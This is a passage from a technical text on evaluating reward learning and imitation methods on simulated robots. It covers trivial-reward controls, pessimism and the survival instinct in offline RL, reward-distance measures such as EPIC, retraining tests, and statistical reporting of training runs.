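| Hopper-random | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 | 0.0% |
| HalfCheetah-random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah-expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 | 0.0% |
| Maze2d-medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 | 86.3% |

On Hopper-medium, the constant reward did slightly better than the benchmark reward. To summarise each row, Shin and colleagues computed

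$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max(R_{\text{bench}}-R_{\text{best}},\,0)}{R_{\text{bench}}-R_{\text{worst}}}\times 100\%,$$

where $R_{\text{bench}}$ is the return with the benchmark reward, and $R_{\text{best}}$ and $R_{\text{worst}}$ are the highest and lowest of the other three returns. For HalfCheetah-random this gives

$$\frac{11.0-(-48.3)}{11.0-(-285.8)}=\frac{59.3}{296.8}=20.0\%.$$

They treated a dataset as suitable for testing reward learning if its degradation was over 20%. The only dataset they kept from a walking or running robot was HalfCheetah-random, whose degradation is almost exactly 20% (19.98% when calculated from the printed returns). An earlier workshop version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), set the threshold at 25%, which HalfCheetah-random would not meet with these returns.

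The percentage also depends heavily on the random policy's score. If the random HalfCheetah had scored −100 instead of −286, the same 59-point gap would be a 53% degradation. Those 59 points equal about 3 metres of running, assuming similar effort. The gap on HalfCheetah-medium is larger, at 112 points or 5.6 metres, but it counts as only 2.5% because the returns there are much larger.

### How much of this is the algorithm's fault

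AWR did poorly on the expert datasets whatever the reward. On HalfCheetah it scored 468 after training on expert data and 4,096 after training on medium data, although the expert recordings show much better running. AWR failed about equally with and without the right reward, so its returns on these robots are weak evidence about whether the reward matters. They also don't support Shin and colleagues' claim that trivial rewards often lead to expert performance on expert data.

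HalfCheetah-random, the only robot dataset that passed the test, has a similar problem. With the benchmark reward, AWR's return was 11, while a robot that never moved would score 0. A return of 11 means the robot travelled about half a metre in 50 seconds if it used little effort, and at most about 30 metres if it applied full torque at every joint throughout.

The HalfCheetah-medium result is more convincing. AWR learned to run there, no episode ended early, and removing all the reward information lowered its return by only 5%.

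AWR copies the recorded actions, giving extra weight to those that led to a higher return than usual from the same state. Shin and colleagues prove that if every reward is zero, all the weights are equal and AWR becomes ordinary behavioural cloning. If the recorded actions come from a mediocre runner, the policy it learns will then be mediocre too.

When episodes can end early, a positive constant reward still carries information, because the return measures how long the episode lasted. AWR then gives more weight to actions from runs in which the Hopper stayed up. This probably explains the Hopper-random row, where the constant reward scored 130 and zero scored 29. If zero were the only control, the degradation would be 90% instead of 0% on that dataset, and 17% on Hopper-medium. The Hopper results suggest that AWR needs little reward information beyond the length of each episode, though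 with three training runs per setting, chance may have affected the scores. Zero is the safer choice for a control that is meant to contain no information.

### What the control does to a published score

Shin and colleagues' own method, Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL), picks pairs of clips from the recordings, asks which is better, learns a reward from the answers and then trains a policy with an offline algorithm. In the benchmark tests a synthetic judge gave the answers. They report scores on a scale where the random policy gets 0 and training on the benchmark reward gets 100. Putting the trivial rewards on the same scale makes the learned reward's contribution visible:

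| Dataset | Constant | Zero | OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 104 | 83 | 94 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 97 | 95 | 103 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 80 | 80 | 114 |
| Maze2d-medium | −16 | −11 | 86 |

(The OPRL column is for the version that asks about pairs on which several reward networks disagree.)

On Hopper-medium, a constant reward scores higher than the learned reward's 94, so that near-complete success is not evidence that the learned reward helped. On HalfCheetah-random, the learned reward beats both controls by 34 points, but in the original units that is only about 100 points of return, or 5 metres. The difference is large on both scales only in the maze, where the recordings show the ball travelling to randomly chosen places, so copying them doesn't take it to the target.

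In a pilot study, six people also taught the ball its target in this maze. The best version of OPRL reached a raw score of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the benchmark reward and at most 45 for the controls. This is good evidence that the people's answers produced the high score, though the study was small and the task very simple.

Another way to rule out the data as the explanation is to train for opposite goals on the same recordings. Shin and colleagues did this with CartPole, a cart with a pole hinged to it. They recorded 1,000 random runs of 200 steps each, none of which could end early, and used preferences to teach three behaviours, including clockwise and counter-clockwise swings. In the recordings, the pole swung in the desired way for an average of 71 steps clockwise and 72 counter-clockwise. The clockwise average rose to 128 after training for clockwise swings, and the counter-clockwise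 average rose to 190 after training for counter-clockwise swings. No single trivial reward could produce both results. Teaching forward and backward running from one mixed dataset would be a comparable test on HalfCheetah.

### Why cautious algorithms succeed with wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested more demanding controls in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Besides a reward of zero, they tried a random reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and the benchmark reward multiplied by −1, which rewards the robot for performing badly. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, and each final score is the average of ten training runs.

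The table shows selected results for two of the algorithms, ATAC and CQL, on D4RL's normalised scale. "Falls removed" means the benchmark reward with the final step of each fall deleted from the data.

| Dataset | Algorithm | Benchmark | Benchmark, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
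| Walker2d-medium | CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| HalfCheetah-random | CQL | 30.7 | – | 1.0 | −1.4 | −5.4 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | CQL | 57.2 | – | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | CQL | 75.2 | – | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |

On Hopper-medium, ATAC did better with a reward that penalised forward hopping than with the correct one. Plain imitation can't explain this, because behavioural cloning scored only 53.3 and the recorded runs averaged 44.3.

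An offline algorithm can't try an action to see what happens, so its estimates for actions outside the data are unreliable. Most such algorithms therefore penalise actions that lead to states the data don't cover, an approach called pessimism. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm in effect maximises whatever reward it receives, subject to staying within the data over the long term. They call this tendency to stay within the data the survival instinct. When the reward is zero, staying within the data is the algorithm's only objective.

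On Hopper, staying within the data is almost the whole task. A recording stops when the robot falls, so a policy can only stay within the data by not falling. The recorded robots were also hopping forward, so the data only show how to stay up while hopping forward. In Hopper-medium, the recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average, while the policy trained on zero reward lasted nearly the full 1,000. The cloned policy lasted 541 steps, because cloning copies one action at a time, including the actions that came just before a fall.

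HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so good and bad running are equally safe ways to stay within the data. Policies trained there with trivial rewards mostly run about as well as the recordings. Hopper-medium-replay is an intermediate case. Its recordings come from many policies, so they show the robot several ways to stay up. ATAC needs the reward to choose among them.

On HalfCheetah-random, CQL gives a different result than AWR did. CQL scores 30.7 with the benchmark reward and 1.0 with zero reward, a degradation of about 97% by Shin and colleagues' formula. The dataset is therefore quite informative when the algorithm can use it. Whether a benchmark can test a learned reward depends on both the dataset and the algorithm, so the control has to use the algorithm from the paper being examined.

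A control can also mislead if it changes more than the reward. When Li and colleagues used wrong rewards, they also deleted the final step of each fall from the data, because otherwise a policy could fall and still stay within the data. Their wrong-reward runs therefore differ from the standard run in both reward and data. On Walker2d-medium, CQL scores 81.4 in the standard run and 2.0 with zero reward, but it scores only 2.1 with the correct reward when the same steps are deleted. The deletion alone is enough to explain the drop. It hardly affects ATAC's results.

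They also used the benchmark score to choose each algorithm's degree of caution, from up to four settings, separately for every dataset and reward. The policies trained on zero reward therefore still benefited indirectly from the benchmark reward, and someone without access to that reward might choose a worse setting.

HalfCheetah-medium-expert shows why one control isn't enough. CQL clearly responds to the reward on this dataset, because it scores 42.4 with the negated reward. The zero-reward control alone would miss this, since CQL scores slightly higher with zero reward than with the benchmark reward. Averaging over the data works about as well here as following the correct reward.

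Li and colleagues suggest summarising a dataset's hidden help as

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{J^*-J_{\text{worst}}},$$

where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest return from the three wrong rewards. (If all three wrong rewards reach $J^*$, the bias counts as infinite.) Taking 100 as the best score, Hopper-medium with ATAC has a bias of 100/8.5, or about 12, and HalfCheetah-random with CQL has a bias of 0.95. A learned reward that scores well in the second setting deserves much more credit.

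The survival instinct applies to offline training. An agent that practises in the simulator isn't limited to recorded data, and a trivial reward helps it mainly through the way episodes end. HalfCheetah episodes don't end early, so a constant reward should not teach an agent to run there when it trains online. If a method clearly beats that control, its learned reward supplied something useful, but the reward could be an accurate copy of the benchmark formula or a crude preference for forward movement. Telling these apart requires a test of the reward itself.

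### Correlation on trajectories the method hasn't seen

A learned reward can be scored without training a policy on it. Take trajectories that played no part in learning, add up the learned reward and the benchmark reward over each, and compute the correlation between the two totals. Brown and colleagues' plots for T-REX are an informal version of this. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, turn the correlation $\rho$ into a distance,

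$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for exact opposition.

A low correlation is a bad sign, but even a reward that contains no information about the task can produce a high one. Li and colleagues found that the benchmark score in Hopper-medium is almost proportional to episode length. A constant reward of 1 per step would therefore correlate almost perfectly with the benchmark return on that dataset. Using trajectories of equal length avoids this problem, because a constant reward then gives every trajectory the same total and the correlation is undefined.

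The correlation between learned and true rewards also depends on the mix of trajectories. If half come from robots that lie still and half from robots that run, any learned reward that scores running above lying still will correlate well with the true reward, even if it ranks the runners badly. A policy trained on the learned reward will mostly run, so the correlation among running trajectories is more relevant.

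The opposite error occurs when two rewards look different but favour the same behaviour. The usual cause is potential shaping, which adds to the reward

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state, $s$ is the state before a step and $s'$ the state after it. Over an episode these additions cancel in the same way as the forward reward's positions did, leaving terms for only the first and last states. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make learning easier. If episodes start in different states, though, it adds a different amount to each total and disturbs the correlation. In a simple task where an agent accelerates along a line towards the origin, Gleave and colleagues measured a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards. That corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.37. The standard walking robots start in nearly the same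 posture every time, so the problem should be smaller there.

### Training a fresh agent on the frozen reward

In adversarial imitation and in Christiano and colleagues' preference method, the reward changes while the policy trains. The published score belongs to a policy that followed the reward through all its intermediate versions. To find out whether the final reward is any good, a researcher can freeze it and train a new agent from scratch. (T-REX already works this way, since it finishes learning the reward before the policy starts.)

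Gleave and colleagues did this in PointMaze, a MuJoCo task in which a point mass has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They compared a network trained directly on the true reward of each step, one trained on synthetic preferences, and two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). AIRL is a relative of GAIL that is designed to leave behind a reusable reward. Returns closer to zero are better, and the figures for fresh agents average nine training runs:

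| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | Fresh agent | Fresh agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true rewards | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Synthetic preferences | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's own policies did about as well as an agent trained on the benchmark reward, but a new agent trained on the rewards AIRL had learned failed badly. A paper that reported only the first result would give the impression that AIRL had learned the benchmark reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is reasonable in the states AIRL's policy visits and misleading elsewhere, including in the states a new agent visits early in training.

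A fresh agent can also fail because of the training algorithm, but here the algorithm succeeded with three other rewards in the same maze. Any retraining test needs at least the benchmark reward as a comparison. On Hopper and similar robots, it also needs fixed-length episodes, because otherwise the fresh agent may stay upright only because falling ends the episode.

Retraining can also succeed when the learned reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the error doesn't show up in retraining. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the person's last choice. For a HalfCheetah reward, A might be running upright, B walking upright and C scraping along on its back.

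The PointMaze result shows that a method can produce a good imitator and still learn a bad reward, so the imitator's score isn't evidence that the reward is good. But PointMaze isn't a walking robot, and the result doesn't show that AIRL rewards always fail when a policy is retrained on them.

### Changing the maze or the body

Moving the wall in PointMaze tests whether the learned reward describes the goal or only the route. A policy copied from the original maze runs into the moved wall, but an agent retrained on a reward for reaching the goal should find the new route. Agents retrained on rewards learned from preferences or from true reward values did so. The AIRL rewards failed, but they had already failed in the original maze, so this test adds little evidence against them.

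Fu, Luo and Levine, who introduced AIRL in 2018, ran this kind of test by disabling some of the legs of the Ant, a simulated walking robot. The altered Ant has to find a different gait. A reward for forward velocity still works on it, while a reward for the old leg movements would hinder it. Changing the body is one of the few tests that can distinguish a reward for moving forward from a reward for moving like the demonstrator when both would produce the same score on the original robot.

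A failure can still have causes other than the reward-learning method. The new body may be harder to control, which training on the benchmark reward would reveal, or the data may have lacked the necessary information. Freire and colleagues built a small task, InitShift, to illustrate the second case. A demonstrator starts at the root of a branching tree and always goes to the best endpoint, but the learner starts on a branch that the demonstrator never entered. The demonstrations don't show which of that branch's two endpoints is better, so no imitation method can reliably pass. Preferences between the two endpoints would provide the missing information.

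If the learned reward also worked on an Ant with a changed body, that would show that the reward doesn't depend on one gait. But it would be little evidence about human preferences, because a network that had learned to reward the velocity input would work on almost any body.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues wanted a comparison that ignores shaping and scale and doesn't require training. Their Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) has four steps:

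1. Choose a coverage distribution, a collection of steps $(s,a,s')$ on which to compare the rewards. Recordings of random or mixed policies are typical choices.
2. Convert each reward $R$ to a standard form that removes any shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn independently at random, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them.

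3. Compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over the chosen steps.
4. Report $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

If a reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, the conversion just subtracts the average. This doesn't change a correlation, so the conversion can be skipped. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to compare rewards from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image fits a description, with true rewards for reaching a goal.

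The shortcut applies to the A, B, C example. Suppose the person's rewards for reaching A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the learned rewards are 2, 0 and 1, and all three states are equally common. Subtracting the averages gives (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). Their correlation is 0.5, so the EPIC distance is $\sqrt{0.5/2}=0.5$. A learned reward of 20, 10 and 0 would have a distance of zero, because it differs from the person's reward only in scale. A robot trained on any of these rewards would go to A.

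The distances in PointMaze mostly agreed with the retraining results. Gleave and colleagues designed one reward, Mirage, to produce misleading results on such tests. It equals the benchmark reward everywhere except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal.

| Reward | Random policy's steps | Expert's steps | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
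| Synthetic preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | under 0.001 | 0.397 |

The four learned rewards rank in the same order in every column. Mirage looks excellent on the random policy's steps and perfect on the expert's because neither policy visits the false goal often. A new agent trained on Mirage found the false goal and scored −30.4. Only the mixture of expert and random steps exposed the problem without training an agent, because the expert's steps get around the wall and the random steps then stray from the path. For a walking robot, the equivalent would be to compare rewards on falls, odd gaits and speeds above the demonstrator's, as well as clean running.

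A small EPIC distance comes with a guarantee. For a finite number of states, the return lost by training on the wrong reward is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward and $K$ is at least 1 and grows if the best policies make moves that the coverage distribution rarely contains. The guarantee is loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 with a typical size of 0.5, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100 points. The bound drops below 100 only when the distance is under 0.125, even with the best possible $K$. A large distance guarantees nothing in either direction, since two very different rewards can still lead to the same behaviour.

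EPIC needs particular care with the forward reward. Written as a change in position, $(x'-x)/\Delta t$, it looks very much like a shaping term, and the conversion in step 2 turns it into

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)(x'-\bar{x})}{\Delta t},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average position. This pays for being far along the track instead of for moving. A learned reward that reads the velocity directly from the observation converts to velocity minus its average. The two rewards agree on nearly every step a robot can take, but their EPIC distance could be large. The conversion averages over pairs of states drawn independently, including jumps that no robot could make, and on those jumps the rewards differ completely. Gleave and colleagues include impossible steps on purpose, since they may become possible in another environment. Anyone who uses EPIC on these robots should define both rewards on the same inputs,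 or a good learned reward may look terrible.

Like return correlation, EPIC requires a known true reward, so it can test a method on a benchmark but can't verify a reward learned from people. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing such rewards with one another instead. If several methods produce similar rewards, those rewards are more likely to be right, though methods trained on the same bad data could produce the same error.

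### Rewards that depend on irrelevant inputs

A reward network may rely on an input that was only correlated with good behaviour in its training data. Most of Ant's observations are contact forces, and some of them could easily correlate with rank in a small set of ranked runs. A network that rewarded a certain pattern of contacts would score similar runs well but misjudge runs with a different gait.

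Freire and colleagues isolate this problem in NoisyObs, a five-by-five grid where the agent has to reach the centre and stay there. The agent receives its two coordinates along with 20 random numbers. One of three GAIL implementations did significantly worse than the other two, so the ability to ignore irrelevant inputs depends on details of the code as well as on the method.

Freire and colleagues also varied the number of meaningless inputs for the preference method from 5 to 500, with 24 training runs per setting on a slightly larger grid. More noise lowered the best returns, but the average return was higher with 50 meaningless inputs than with 5. They think the noise made the true reward harder to recover but also kept the policy from settling too early, so it explored more and produced more varied clips to compare. If so, something other than a better learned reward raised the average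 return.

A trained reward network can also be tested directly by replacing the forward velocity in recorded HalfCheetah steps with values from other steps and measuring how much the predicted reward changes. The same test is then repeated for each of the other inputs. If the network learned the benchmark formula, velocity should account for nearly all the change. If torso height or a joint angle accounts for much of it, the network has learned something else, which could be a spurious cue or, with human labels, a real preference about posture. Tests with a changed body or a new set of labelled clips could help distinguish the two.

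## Setting up and reporting a fair comparison

Many misleading scores on these robots come from choices that researchers make carelessly before training, or leave open until they have seen the results. They can avoid this by settling the choices in advance, in this order:

1. State the claim. A paper might claim that its policy matches the demonstrator's behaviour, that its method recovered the reward, that its policy exceeds the demonstrator, or that it follows a person's intention.
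2. Choose an environment in which the claim could fail. On the standard Hopper, for example, a robot can learn to avoid falling from the episode endings alone.
3. Fix the environment's version, the episode length and the termination condition, and keep them the same for every method.
4. Choose the controls, which are extra training runs that leave out whatever the method should contribute.
5. Decide how to measure success, how many times to train each method and how to tune its settings.
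6. Report distance, episode length and return separately, with the result of every run and every setting that differs from the default.

The last item matters more than it used to, because an environment's name no longer identifies the robot. Version 5 of the Farama Foundation's environments can load other robot models. The announcement includes examples that run "Ant-v5" with two commercial four-legged robots, the ANYmal B and the Unitree Go1. These examples also lower the control weight from 0.5 to 0.001 in one case and 0.05 in the other, so returns from the default ant and these two robots aren't comparable.

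### Matching the measure to the claim

Each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Suitable environment | Indispensable measure | Indispensable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the demonstrator's behaviour | same body and episode rules as the demonstrations | difference in visited states or gait from demonstrations kept out of training | behavioural cloning on the same demonstrations |
| Recovers the reward | fixed-length episodes, with everything the reward depends on in the observations | agreement between the two rewards on varied behaviour, including falls | a fresh agent trained on the benchmark reward, beside one trained on the frozen learned reward |
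| Exceeds the demonstrator | HalfCheetah, or another robot with fixed-length episodes | distance, compared with the best demonstration | the same algorithm with a trivial reward |
| Follows a person's intention | a task whose goal nobody has given the learner as a formula | new human judgements of the final behaviour | a policy trained on a formula written from the same instructions |

The first two claims, about imitation and reward recovery, are easy to confuse because inverse reinforcement learning aims at both. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures imitation by comparing the probabilities of the expert's and the learner's trajectories, and separately measures reward recovery by the error in the learned reward's parameters.

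Most papers use neither measure. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) found that scores based on the environment's reward are the most common. These scores are most relevant to the third claim, but even for that claim they are imperfect because they include the survival bonus.

### Two Hoppers with the same return

Suppose two methods learn from recordings of a Hopper that runs at 3 metres per second without falling. Method A's robot never falls but moves at 1.4 metres per second. Method B's robot matches the demonstrator's speed but falls after 600 of the 1,000 steps. The table adds two controls and leaves out effort. All the numbers are invented.

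| Policy | Speed (m/s) | Steps | Distance | Survival bonus | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 3.0 | 1,000 | 24.0 m | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Method A | 1.4 | 1,000 | 11.2 m | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| Method B | 3.0 | 600 | 14.4 m | 600 | 2,400 |
| Constant positive reward | 0.0 | 1,000 | 0 m | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Behavioural cloning | 3.0 | 550 | 13.2 m | 550 | 2,200 |

A and B tie on return, and both would get a normalised score of about 0.60. B travels 29% farther, but someone who mainly wants a robot that stays upright would choose A.

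The comparison with the controls does not show that either method's learned reward contributed much. A robot trained with a constant reward also stays up for all 1,000 steps, so A's perfect survival is not evidence of a good learned reward. The 11.2 metres A travels could be evidence, but cloning travels further. B travels 1.2 metres further than cloning, which is 0.4 seconds of running, so simple copying could explain nearly all of its performance.

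The results in the cloning row could easily have been different. If the cloned Hopper had moved at 1 metre per second and fallen after 100 steps, it would have covered 0.8 metres and scored 200. B's 14.4 metres would then have been good evidence for its method, even though B's own results would have been the same.

To test why A's robot stays up, A needs to be trained again with fixed-length episodes, alongside a run on the benchmark reward. If A's robot still stays up, the learned reward probably contains information about falling.

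### How many training runs

B's figures are averages over training runs, and a much less reliable method could produce the same averages. Suppose B's robot completes all 1,000 steps at 3 metres per second in five of ten runs, and falls after 200 steps in the other five. The averages are still 600 steps, 14.4 metres and 2,400 points, but half the runs score 4,000 and the other half score 800.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a confidence interval,

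$$\bar{X} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the average of $n$ runs and $s$ is their standard deviation. For a 95% interval, the multiplier $t$ is 1.96 with very many runs, 2.26 with ten and 2.78 with five. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true average. For B's ten runs, the interval goes from about 1,190 to 3,610, so the experiment hardly constrains B's average at all.

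Each run has to train a policy from start to finish. Testing one trained policy for 50 episodes estimates that policy's return well but doesn't show how the next training run would turn out.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that published comparisons typically used three to ten runs per task, and often five or fewer. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed that averages of five runs can mislead. They trained the algorithm TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a statistical test found the difference significant (p = 0.0016). The example doesn't show how often this happens, because it is only one of 126 ways to split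 ten runs into two groups of five.

The choice of implementation also had a large effect. With networks of the same size, three implementations of TRPO averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on HalfCheetah, which correspond to at least 97, 42 and 10 metres. A new method could therefore appear to score several times higher than TRPO if its inventors used the weakest implementation as their baseline.

Some robots separate algorithms much better than others. These are Henderson and colleagues' averages, with 95% intervals in brackets:

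| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5,037 (3,664–6,574) | 1,632 (607–2,370) |
| ACKTR | 3,888 (2,288–5,131) | 2,546 (1,875–3,217) |
| PPO | 3,043 (1,920–4,165) | 2,715 (2,589–2,847) |
| TRPO | 1,255 (999–1,464) | 2,965 (2,854–3,076) |

DDPG has the highest average on HalfCheetah and the lowest on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, though, its interval overlaps with those of ACKTR and PPO, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

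Mania and colleagues' 100 runs on Humanoid show the same variability. After 21 minutes of training, half the runs had reached a return of 6,000. If a paper had reported just three runs, there would have been about a one-in-eight chance that all three came from the faster half.

Different comparisons need different numbers of runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) proposes using power analysis to calculate how many are needed to detect a difference of a given size. As a rough rule, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ requires about $16\,(s/d)^2$ runs per method, where $s$ is the standard deviation of returns between runs. If $s$ is 600 points on Hopper, detecting a true difference of 400 points requires about 36 runs per method, while detecting a difference of 1,200 points requires about four. Five runs can therefore be enough to test a method that triples the distance travelled,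 but too few for one that increases it by 10%.

The bootstrap is a common alternative to the formula above. It draws thousands of new sets of runs at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and computes the average of each set. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of those averages. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons because it doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve, but warns that it usually needs more data. Agarwal and colleagues found that its intervals are too narrow with only three runs.

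They also recommend replacing the average with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. A single extreme run barely affects it, which is useful for ranking algorithms across many tasks. But it can hide failures that matter for a walking robot, because failing completely in two of ten runs barely lowers the interquartile mean. Their other proposal, the performance profile, shows these failures by plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score. For the unreliable version of B, the plot would drop from 100% to 50% at 800 points and stay flat until 4,000.

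The more comparisons a paper makes, the more likely it is to report a difference that arose by chance. If it makes 25 independent comparisons and none of the differences is real, there is a 72% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for this. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 25 would need a 99.8% confidence interval.

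### Tuning on the hidden reward

Researchers usually choose a method's hyperparameters (settings such as network size and learning rate) by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the highest benchmark return. The hidden reward therefore still influences the result.

Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, object that anyone who had this reward could train on it directly and wouldn't need imitation. The practice has continued. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluated each hyperparameter combination ten times during training and chose the one with the highest average reward.

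Choosing the setting with the best score also inflates its reported score. Suppose a researcher tries 25 equally good settings, and returns have a standard deviation of 300 points between runs. On average, the best of the 25 will score about 590 points above the true average by luck, which on Hopper is equivalent to travelling an extra 4.7 metres. Training the chosen setting again with new seeds removes this error, but not the advantage of having used the hidden reward to choose it.

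Hussenot and colleagues measured that advantage. They trained more than 10,000 agents on the five standard robots and four simulated hand tasks, using behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation and a third method based on the Wasserstein distance. They then simulated a researcher who tries 25 settings and has to choose one without seeing the reward. These were the main substitutes:

| Substitute for the reward | What it measures | How well it chose settings |
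|---|---|---|
| State divergence | Wasserstein distance between the imitator's states and the demonstrator's | best overall |
| Action error | difference in actions in the demonstrated states | worse, though some choices still reached at least 75% of the demonstrator's score |
| Novelty | how unfamiliar the imitator's states are to a network trained on the demonstrations | well on the standard robots, less well on the hand tasks |
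| Learned return | total of the method's own learned reward | poorly, and usually worse than action error |

When state divergence was used to choose both the method and its settings, the imitators scored about as well as the demonstrator, which is encouraging for people who have no reward function. On the hand tasks, however, each of the three methods did much worse when tuned with any of the substitutes than when tuned with the hidden reward. Published results on such tasks could therefore seriously overstate how well the methods would work for a user without that reward.

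When settings were chosen using the hidden reward, all three methods, including cloning, matched or beat the demonstrator on almost every task. Hussenot and colleagues, who did not thin the demonstrations, argue that scores above the demonstrator's are an artefact of choosing settings this way, because all three methods are designed only to copy. Checking a claim that an imitation method exceeds the demonstrator therefore requires knowing how the researchers chose its settings.

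For preference learning, a natural substitute is to hold back some of the labelled comparisons and choose the settings whose reward predicts them best. This test is indirect, because a reward can predict the labels on existing clips well and still give the wrong scores when a policy moves in ways those clips don't show.

In a fair comparison, researchers try the same number of settings for every method, including the controls. Using identical settings for every method is not enough. Orsini and colleagues found that the best learning rate for an adversarial method's classifier can be more than 100 times lower than the best one for its policy, so a value that suits one method can make another perform badly. Reporting two scores per method, one after tuning on the hidden reward and one after tuning without it, is also useful because the gap shows how much the method depends on information its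 users won't have.

### What the available environments can test

Newer suites mostly use models of real humanoid robots and score them against recorded human motion. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) offers nine humanoids, three models of the human body and four quadruped robots, with motion-capture recordings for each humanoid. Users can turn off the termination condition or choose from several others, which makes it easy to test what information a method gets from the way episodes end.

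LocoMuJoCo's developers warn that return and episode length show how long a policy survives, not how closely it follows the recording, so they provide three measures of similarity. The Euclidean measure compares the robot with the recording at the same instant, so it penalises a correct movement that comes slightly late. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses time to line the two up before comparing them. The Fréchet distance also lines them up, but reports the largest deviation. For fully trained policies, the three measures gave nearly the same ranking, so agreement between them adds little evidence.

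Their own comparison shows how easy it is to leave out a control. On a Unitree H1 humanoid, policies trained by PPO had about 1.8 times less joint error than policies trained by GAIL, over 12 motions with five runs each. But PPO's reward measured closeness to the recording at every step, while GAIL had to learn its reward from a classifier. The result shows that a hand-written tracking reward is very useful when a recording exists, but not that GAIL is a poor way to learn a reward.

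The suite's speed also makes it harder to justify using only a few runs. It can simulate a Unitree G1 humanoid at up to about 730,000 steps per second on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, ten runs of 25 million steps each would take under six minutes to simulate, although training the networks would add to this.

Al-Hafez and colleagues also describe the main alternatives. HumanoidBench has 27 walking and manipulation tasks but no demonstrations, so it can't test imitation without extra data. MyoSuite models human muscles and also lacks demonstrations. ProtoMotions and MimicKit are toolkits for training robots to follow motions, without a fixed dataset or a shared set of similarity measures. MuJoCo Playground and mjlab are fast simulators with walking and motion-following tasks, but users have to supply most of the recordings. These judgements come from a competing team, though most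 concern features that are easy to check.

A measure of similarity to a recording can still miss what people notice. In *HumanTracker*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 153 hours of motion from 24 professional performers and tested four systems that make a humanoid follow it. On fast movements such as jumps and kicks, one system, TWIST2, had a slightly lower joint error than another, SONIC (0.112 radians against 0.118), but it completed only 40% of the motions, while SONIC completed 82%. This mismatch is partly because the joint error covers only the time before a robot fails, so a robot that fails early avoids the hardest parts.

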